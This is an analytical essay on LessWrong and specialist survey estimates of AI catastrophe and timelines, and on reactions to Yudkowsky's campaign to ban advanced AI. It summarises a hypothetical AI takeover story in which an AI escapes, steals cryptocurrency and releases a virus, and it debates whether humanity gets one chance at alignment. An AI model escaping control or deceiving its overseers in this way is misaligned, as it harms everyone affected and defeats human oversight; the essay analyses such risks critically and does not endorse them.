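This doesn't rule out influence. Nearly everyone who answered had read at least some Yudkowsky, so he might have raised the whole group's estimates by the same amount, which would not show up in a correlation within the group. The correlation would probably also have been stronger if the question had been about AI alone. Still, if members in 2014 had mostly copied their estimates from MIRI, its supporters and doubters should have differed more than they did.

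### Members expect superhuman AI much sooner

The clearest change is in the answers to a question about what year the singularity will occur, which the census has asked in nearly the same form since it began. The singularity is a loosely defined moment when machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what follows.

| Census | Median year | Middle half of answers | People who answered |
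|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | not given | not given |
| 2011 | 2080 | 2050–2150 | not given |
| 2014 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 1,177 |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2033–2060 | 397 |
| 2024 | 2040 | 2032–2060 | 201 |

The median date members gave moved more than twenty years later between 2009 and 2014, then moved fifty years earlier. The change in who answered could not easily explain this, because three quarters of respondents gave 2060 or later in 2014, while three quarters gave 2060 or earlier in 2024.

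The singularity question is ambiguous. Alexander told people to leave it blank if they didn't think there would be a singularity, so the answers come only from those who think it might happen. One respondent commented that they had put 2350 even though they thought a singularity less than 50% likely, because they read the question as asking when it would come if it came at all. In 2011, Alexander also worried that people were giving answers closer to 2100 because they had just seen that year in the catastrophe question. He swapped the order of the two questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

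Fewer than a quarter of respondents in 2016 gave a date as early as the median in the 2022 census, so estimates moved earlier at some point between the two surveys. According to LessWrong's *Surveys* page, the 2022 census did not open until 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. The interval therefore includes nearly all the progress in language models up to ChatGPT, as well as Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" and "AGI Ruin". The results don't show whether members shortened their timelines after using ChatGPT or after reading Yudkowsky.

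Screwtape gives the obvious explanation, which is that anyone looking back over the previous five years in 2016 would have seen far less money going into AI and fewer public advances than someone doing the same in 2023. I think this explains most of the change. Yudkowsky had been predicting superintelligence throughout the years when members' predicted dates were getting later, so his opinion can't have been the only influence on them.

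Earlier dates may also account for much of the rise in the catastrophe estimates. In 2014 at least a quarter of those who gave a year for the singularity put it at 2150 or later, too late for a resulting disaster to count as one before 2100. For example, a member might always have thought that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of killing nearly everyone if it arrived. If they put the chance of its arriving by 2100 at 50% in 2014 and 90% now, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by then would have risen 12 points, from 15% to 27%, which is about as large as the rise in the census.

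In 2023 Screwtape also asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now. The median of the 425 answers was 2030, and the middle half ran from 2026 to 2035. A few people answered that it had already happened. Respondents evidently expected about ten years between AI that matches experts and the singularity, so the two dates are estimates of different things.

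### Are these people good at predicting AI?

Most of the census probabilities are about events that can't be checked for decades, but in 2023 Screwtape added some that could be settled within about a year. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that, by May 2024, someone would build a language model that made things up no more often than human experts. Respondents were more optimistic about this than traders on the prediction market Screwtape used for comparison. The GPT-5 result suggests that members expected progress a little too soon, but one product launch is weak evidence of how well they judge AI.

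Screwtape later scored the 80 people who had answered all of that year's checkable questions, which also covered the stock market, the war in Gaza and the weight of a Mars rover. Screwtape used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The average score was 0.213 overall and 0.212 for people who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of them, and the worst had read nearly all. There were too few questions to trust the differences between groups, as Screwtape noted, but these scores give no sign that reading more Yudkowsky makes members' probabilities more accurate.

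### What AI risk specialists said in 2021 and 2026

People who work on AI risk for a living are a separate group, although 23.8% of respondents to the 2024 census considered themselves members of the AI alignment community. Occasional small surveys have collected these workers' estimates.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He had been arguing on the EA Forum about an analysis that he thought gave too low a probability to some kinds of AI disaster, and he wanted to know what specialists believed. He asked how likely it was that the future would be far worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. He also asked how likely this outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

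The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. It makes sense that the second figures are higher. A disaster would count under the second question but not the first if researchers solved alignment and a careless company ignored the solution, or if no amount of research could solve alignment.

These numbers surprised at least some readers. Before Bensinger published them, a forum user commenting on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* guessed that the first question would have a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, which was less than a third of the real median. The user's own answer was about 4%.

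A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* was puzzled that the estimates were so much higher than those from earlier surveys of somewhat similar people. The commenter suspected that pessimists had been more likely to reply, or that something about the survey had encouraged high answers. Bensinger himself had suggested that some respondents had been following the forum argument and might have been influenced by the figures in it. He had also suggested that they knew he thought the risk was high and might have wanted to give an answer he would approve of.

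Missing replies could make a large difference. If the 73 people who didn't answer would have averaged 10% on the first question, the mean for all 117 would have been about 18% instead of 30%. But they might just as well have been too busy to answer, or more pessimistic than those who did.

The second survey, from February 2026, covers 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security who agreed to share their answers publicly. They gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The median year by which they thought AGI at least 50% likely was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. About a fifth of respondents gave it at least an even chance by 2030, and almost three quarters did by 2035.

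Some EA Forum readers questioned who the respondents were. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety* had little trust in anonymous AI safety "experts". Another had never heard of the summit and, when searching for its name, had found only the survey. Someone replied that it was a small event, separate from the large EA Global conferences, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the effective altruism movement.

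The reply explains what the event was but doesn't answer the objection about anonymity, since readers still can't check whether the 59 know more about AI than anyone else. A summit on existential security will also attract few people who think existential risk is exaggerated, and attendees who kept their answers private might have been either more or less pessimistic than the rest. So although the figures fairly describe what 59 people at one meeting thought, they are a poor estimate of what the whole field thinks.

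### Why the two surveys don't make a trend

The two surveys don't show whether specialists became more or less worried over five years, because the answer depends on which of Bensinger's questions is used as the baseline. The median rises from 20% to 25% if the baseline is his first question, and falls from 30% to 25% if it is his second.

Another 2021 survey makes the problem worse. It asked a similar group for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, whether or not a lack of safety research was the reason. This broader question should produce higher answers, but the median was only 10% and the mean 23%. If this survey is the starting point, the median more than doubles by 2026.

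| Survey | What people estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | drastic loss of the future's value, from too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021, second question | drastic loss of the future's value, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Other specialist survey, 2021 | existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
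| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The three medians from 2021 differ from one another by up to 20 points, which is more than any of them differs from the 2026 figure. The surveys also asked about different outcomes. A future in which humans survive and stay in charge but waste most of their opportunities could count as a drastic loss of value, but it would not count under the summit's question. Bensinger set no deadline, while the summit's question covered only the period to 2100. None of the surveys followed the same people over time. The results suggest that specialists in both years typically gave estimates between 10% and 30%, far below Yudkowsky's 95%, but they don't show whether the typical specialist's estimate changed.

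### How do AI researchers in general compare?

AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, people who publish AI research, most of whom have no connection with LessWrong. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. The median at the 2026 summit was five times as high, even though that question had a shorter deadline. LessWrong's 30% in 2024 was six times as high, but it included disasters unrelated to AI.

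We can't tell from the gap who is right. People who think AI will probably go well have little reason to attend a summit on existential security or spend time on LessWrong, so those groups would be more worried than average even if their judgment were no better. But an expert in making AI systems work may have spent very little time thinking about what would happen if one became more capable than people. Still, a median of 5% is startling from people assessing their own profession's work.

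Small changes in these medians mean very little. The *2022 AI expert survey results* put AI Impacts' median for extremely bad outcomes at 5% or 10%, depending on which version of the question respondents received. Because respondents tend to choose round numbers, a few more or fewer pessimists can move the median from one to the other. Someone who compared a 10% from one year with a 5% from the next could conclude that researchers' fear of AI had halved when hardly anyone had changed their answer.

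AI Impacts found a larger change when it asked AI researchers about priorities. In 2016, 49% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did at the time, and in 2022, 69% thought so. Most of these researchers had no reason to defer to Yudkowsky, so their growing concern is some evidence that AI progress could have worried LessWrong's members over the same years without his influence.

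## How have members responded to Yudkowsky's public campaign to stop AI development?

Since 2023 Yudkowsky has been trying to persuade governments and the public to ban the development of more powerful AI. Many people in and around the rationalist community are glad he is warning a wider audience. Far fewer share his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, and some who fear extinction themselves think his campaign does harm. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose to publish their opinions, and quieter members may think differently.

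### The *Time* article

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* ran on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) praised the signatories. He had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

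Yudkowsky guessed that it could take at least 30 years to make superhuman AI safe, so he wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, including by their own militaries. They would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit over the years, because better algorithms would let people do more with less computing power. He might have allowed AI that worked only on biology, but would have dropped this exception if it complicated matters.

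His remarks on enforcement caused the most argument. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear the cluster more than a war with that country, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Readers of the EA Forum, most of them presumably effective altruists, discussed this under a post that quoted *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at length. One objected that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks even on countries that had never signed the treaty. Another replied that the members of the Biological Weapons Convention might also use force against a non-member that openly broke its rules, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. A third pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor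 in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone answered that China, unlike those two countries, has nuclear weapons.

One opponent of the plan conceded that it made sense for anyone whose P(doom) was above 99%, but thought it "absolutely insane" for anyone below 20%. If enforcing a ban added 5 percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war and removed four fifths of the risk from AI, someone who put the AI risk at 95% would expect it to fall by 76 points, to 19%. Someone who put it at 5% would expect it to fall by only 4 points, to 1%, which is a smaller change than the added risk of war. Two people who agree about foreign affairs could therefore disagree completely about the policy because their estimates of P(doom) differ. This comparison treats a nuclear war as being as bad as extinction, which favours the plan's opponents, since many people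 would probably survive one.

Members also worried about how outsiders would react. One forum user sent the article to four friends outside effective altruism and AI. The first didn't understand why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought it sensible to slow down drastically, since experts took the danger seriously. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to show how outsiders in general would react, but their answers suggest that readers could dislike the tone and still take the warning seriously. Another user expected the article to make the field lose the goodwill of people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world.

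### What the book asks governments to do

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a more detailed plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

| | *Time* article, 2023 | Book, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | worldwide ban on large training runs | treaty between leading countries to ban further AI progress |
| Chips | close large clusters and track all GPUs sold | international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 |
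| Research | lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve | ban research that makes powerful AI easier to train |
| Countries that refuse | airstrikes, even at some risk of nuclear war | the same, if other measures fail |
| How long | indefinitely | decades |

The ban on research is the book's biggest addition to the article's plan. A limit on chips becomes less useful whenever someone discovers how to train the same AI with fewer of them. The article proposed to keep lowering the limit in response. Under the book's plan, governments would also try to prevent such discoveries.

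The authors would let people keep using existing AI tools and favour exceptions for supervised medical AI. They tentatively suggest using the extra decades to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on alignment. In their view, governments that aren't convinced should at least prepare to halt development later, a step they consider worthwhile but not enough. They ask officials to say publicly that their country would join a treaty, so that no country has to fear stopping alone. They say everyone else can protest, vote and talk to people they know.

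### What did reviewers agree with?

The table compares six responses from people who already knew the arguments well: Scott Alexander's *Book review*, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* in the magazine *Asterisk*, Buck Shlegeris's *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Will MacAskill's comments under Rob Bensinger's essay *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "IABIED" is short for the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

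| Reader | How likely is a catastrophe? | Does the argument persuade them? | Do they want the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | under 25% | the basic case does, the takeover story doesn't | sensible if the authors are right; he works for smaller measures |
| Collier | a real danger, no figure | no | no |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | no | no, but he wants the option of slowing down later |
| Shlegeris | more likely than MacAskill thinks | the basic case does, the near-certainty doesn't | no, he would put most effort into other measures |
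| Mowshowitz | less likely than the authors think | mostly | would support it, and wants smaller measures too |
| Harms | the likeliest outcome | yes | supports slowing down and monitoring chips |

None of the six dismisses the danger. Harms, who comes closest to accepting the whole case, is an alignment researcher at MIRI and so a colleague of the authors. This doesn't make his arguments worse, but it means the book's most detailed defence did not come from someone it had newly convinced.

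Some readers also recommended the book without believing the claim in its title. Alexander thought it was a good introduction for ordinary people. Shlegeris liked the first two parts far more than he had expected, though he would tell people to skip the third, which covers policy. Mowshowitz praised the book highly but said its authors were overconfident. Collier told newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, which she thought made the argument better.

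Alexander's "under 25%" is also lower than his 2023 estimate of about a third. If he meant roughly the same thing both times, he had already become somewhat more optimistic before the book came out.

### Does gradual progress give humanity more than one chance?

The main dispute about the argument is over Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump to superhuman ability. She argues, much as Christiano did in 2022, that if AI improves steadily, researchers can learn from their mistakes on weaker systems. She complains that the book has two sentences on fast takeoff and no defense of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff.

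Collier also points out that Yudkowsky has kept the same conclusion even though the technology has changed completely. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would design an AI by hand, and he expected its values to become alien as it improved itself. He and Soares now say that an AI will have alien values because nobody designs it by hand. The conclusion may be true however AI is built, but then the way companies train AI is not evidence for it. She thinks the evidence from today's systems is more mixed than Yudkowsky and Soares admit. They cite Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist in 2023, as an example of an AI developing in a strange way. Collier answers that jealousy is a very human failing, as one might expect from a system trained on human writing, and that developers have since made such outbursts extremely rare. She agrees that the same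 techniques may not work on much more capable AI.

Harms compares a superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers might have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, he says, researchers can learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they can't get experience from it with an AI strong enough to succeed. As Harms understands him, Yudkowsky thinks present research is relevant but insufficient for such a hard problem.

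In a reply under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a commenter who appears to be Collier rejects the idea that there is one level of intelligence at which an AI can take over. The commenter argues that AI might surpass human experts at many things and still be unable to defeat humanity on its own, and that what happened then would depend on how people responded, perhaps with the help of other AIs.

Gradual progress can make the first chance much better, though Harms is right that it gives nobody a second chance against an AI that has already won. A pilot's first solo flight is also a single attempt at which failure can be fatal, and most pilots survive it because they have practised with an instructor. The authors can therefore be nearly certain only if practice on weaker AI will almost never be enough. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this, since researchers may have AI systems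 to help them and may gain time by keeping untrustworthy ones under control. One reader asked in reply why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. That doubt is a good reason to worry, and perhaps to stop, but it doesn't support a figure of 95%.

The same disagreement extends to the book's story of how an AI might take over. A company discovers that its new AI, Sable, becomes much more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once. Copies of Sable escape, steal cryptocurrency to pay for computers, and release a virus that gives people cancer. Humanity then hands over huge amounts of computing power so that AI can search for cures. Alexander objects that the authors invented a technique to produce exactly the sort of jump that more moderate people doubt. Harms says they chose an AI that can't improve itself much until late in the story to show that their argument doesn't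 need an intelligence explosion. Both descriptions seem accurate, because Sable becomes dangerous before its makers notice, even though it doesn't redesign itself into a superintelligence at first.

### Is it better to ask for less?

MacAskill had written in a short review that the ban was extremely unlikely to happen, might do harm, and distracted from more practical measures. It could do harm if, for example, only the leading companies stopped, because others could catch up and more companies would be racing when development resumed. He prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk a little.

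*A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* portrayed MacAskill as fairly content with how things were going. He answered that he thought the situation was crazy, favoured government monitoring of computing power, and considered it extremely valuable to be able to slow AI down in future. He was unsure whether to slow it down now, and leaned slightly towards thinking faster progress was currently good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner. Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident about MacAskill's views.

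Their agreement led to a further argument about what the book should have emphasised. Bensinger said that MIRI cared much more about whether people wanted a slowdown and close monitoring than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50% or higher. Shlegeris replied that the authors had built the book around the stronger claim, which he and MacAskill thought they had failed to justify, so reviewers were entitled to criticise that claim. This seems fair, because the book argues that everyone will die, even if MIRI mainly wants readers to agree that the risk is high enough to stop.

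MacAskill also gave an example of possible harm. In 2024 he tried to persuade someone who feared an AI takeover to start funding AI safety. This person was rich enough to double all charitable spending on the field. The conversation failed because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea that seemed so hopeless. MacAskill guessed that the *Time* article was a big reason. If he was right, the article may have cost the field a great deal of money, but nobody has counted the donors it attracted.

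Mowshowitz defends Yudkowsky's refusal to compromise, arguing that if small measures would hardly help, it makes sense to ask for a large one even when it is unpopular. Suppose someone with a P(doom) of 95% can either win modest rules that they think would cut it by 2 percentage points or campaign for a ban that they think would cut it by 60. The campaign is the better choice if it raises the chance of a ban by more than about 3.3 percentage points. For someone at 10% who thinks modest rules would cut it by 3 points and a ban by 6, the campaign would have to raise the chance by more than 50 points. In practice people can often do both, and Mowshowitz thinks they should, because he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about what smaller measures can achieve.

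Reviewers also disagreed about how much economic harm a ban would do. Collier wrote that the proposed limits on chips would wreck the world economy. Harms replied that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, that hardly anyone keeps that many at home, and that existing AI products could continue. He argued that people would miss out on future gains but would not become poorer than they are now. His argument is stronger for most of the economy, although investors who had paid for data centres expecting better AI could lose a lot of money.

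Alexander thought the authors spent too long on how inspectors and airstrikes would work. He said countries already know how to run an arms control agreement once they want one, and he was more interested in how to make them want one. He admitted that his doubts might not count for much, because he had once doubted that writing a Harry Potter novel was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, and the novel went on to bring many talented students into AI safety.

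### The Harvard survey

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether the book's argument changes minds. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The researchers used the same survey before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

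The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents chose the same range both times.

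| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher range afterwards | Gave a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views the most. This could be because the others had already taken the arguments into account, or because a good speaker impressed people who didn't know the counterarguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

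The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. Even before Soares spoke, their median answer was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. There was also no control group of similar people who heard a different talk, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than, say, a wish to please the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey or could not be matched to a second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was about four points rather than six.

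Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book and was the evening's speaker, so he had an obvious interest in the result. The paper acknowledges most of these limitations. A follow-up some months later would have shown whether the change lasted.

The survey had no question about whether respondents belonged to the rationalist community. But if its pattern holds more widely, the book probably had little effect on the estimates of longtime LessWrong users, most of whom had already heard its arguments many times.

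### Elmore's criticisms

Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, which helps people lobby Congress for a halt to advanced AI development. She used to move in effective altruist and rationalist circles but has distanced herself from both. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, she put her P(doom) at 50 to 60%. She wants elected governments to deal with the danger and thinks the technical people who first worried about it have been strangely reluctant to let them.

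In a later episode she accused Yudkowsky of alienating people with his public behavior, which she said damaged the cause and made her own work harder. Shapira, the podcast's host and a PauseAI volunteer, replied that she was asking too much of the man who had laid the foundations of AI safety. He also feared that infighting among campaigners would weaken the movement.

Elmore talks to politicians and volunteers, so she may well know what puts them off. But she and Shapira described Congress as suddenly more receptive in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Shapira said that congressional staff who had flatly rejected a treaty were asking a few weeks later how much money the government should give its AI safety institute. Yudkowsky's behaviour evidently hadn't put them off permanently, though it could have made them harder to persuade.

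Her second criticism is about consent. For years, she said, Yudkowsky wanted a small team at MIRI to build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act" that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. She calls this a coup against everyone on Earth and says he has never publicly questioned whether it was acceptable to try. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the project advanced. He also thought Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal dealt with consent, because the AI would have pursued what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Elmore asked when Yudkowsky would have started to involve anyone else.

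Shapira's second reply confuses acting in people's interests with having their consent. A surgeon who operates because a patient would have agreed, had they understood the benefits, may be doing the first but does not have the second. If the AI's makers had misjudged what people would want, nobody could have refused. However, Elmore's objection hardly applies to the present campaign, because Yudkowsky now asks governments to sign a treaty, which voters in a democracy can reject, whereas they could not have voted on a pivotal act.

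### Vassar's case against the pause movement

Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) around 2010, told Shapira in another 2026 episode that the chance of doom was a single-digit percentage by 2027 and in the tens of percent by 2050. He wanted to separate sudden extinction from disempowerment, which he considers the default.

Vassar nevertheless opposes the people who campaign for a pause more strongly than the idea itself. He called them "bad people" and said they turn AI into a political issue out of weakness and cowardice. He also claimed that nobody who calls for international cooperation on AI really believes such cooperation makes humanity more likely to survive. He hoped to persuade Shapira to stop spreading fear. Shapira replied that the public needed to become more frightened, and quickly.

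A person could share Vassar's estimate and oppose a pause for good reasons, such as the fear that governments would misuse control over AI. Vassar's claim about what campaigners secretly believe is much harder to defend. Shapira supports a pause and says he expects it to help, and Vassar would need evidence that Shapira and thousands of others are lying or deceiving themselves. But the interview shows that someone can work closely with Yudkowsky for years and take the risk seriously without supporting his campaign.

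### Do warnings of doom encourage violence?

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, setting fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), prosecutors accused Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of trying to kill Altman and a security guard. They allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Henrys, in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*, adds that authorities were treating the attack as domestic terrorism.

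Police said the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" from AI. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example. PauseAI said he had no role in the organisation but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although moderators had marked one as ambiguous. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who might have helped him. At a hearing in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

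A second attack apparently followed within days. Shapira said someone had fired a gun at or near Altman's house, and he thought it was a copycat attack. He wasn't sure how much the press had reported about it, and the motive is unclear.

Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people needed to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Others blamed Yudkowsky by name. Steven Balik, an investor who debated the matter with Shapira, said that someone who mentions airstrikes is calling for bombing, and called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar charge when the *Time* article appeared. But Balik also thought most of what Yudkowsky said was empty talk, and he blamed the AI companies too, for frightening and confusing people by describing their products in mystical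 terms.

Shapira replied that Yudkowsky had described how governments might enforce a treaty. Most people who think a state may use force to stop another from building nuclear weapons do not think a private citizen may firebomb a scientist's house. He added that when the suspect hinted on PauseAI's forum at taking matters into his own hands, other members had told him clearly that they did not do that. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also warns of the dangers of AI, condemned the attack.

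Shapira is right about what the article says. Yudkowsky proposed a policy for states, and his "Death With Dignity" post from the year before warned readers against acting unethically out of desperation. But a warning of AI doom can make violence more likely without calling for it. If a frightened young man believes that a few executives are about to kill his family, he may see an attack as self-defence, and it takes only one such person in a very large audience. The distinction between states and private citizens doesn't answer this more serious version of Balik's charge.

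The risk that a warning will provoke violence has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Doctors and climate scientists also have to report frightening things, and the public would be worse off if they kept quiet because someone might react badly. Campaigners can still reduce the danger by explaining why violence would fail even if their own assumptions are right. If Altman had died, OpenAI and its competitors would almost certainly have continued their work, and the people asking for a treaty would have found it much harder to get others to listen.

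Nobody has shown that the suspect had read Yudkowsky, let alone that the *Time* article influenced him. The authorities released only excerpts from the document, and Fox LA noted that it was unclear what had led someone who posted on a forum to travel across the country to attack a house. A trial may reveal more about what he had read, but a clear link in one case would not show how often such warnings lead to violence.
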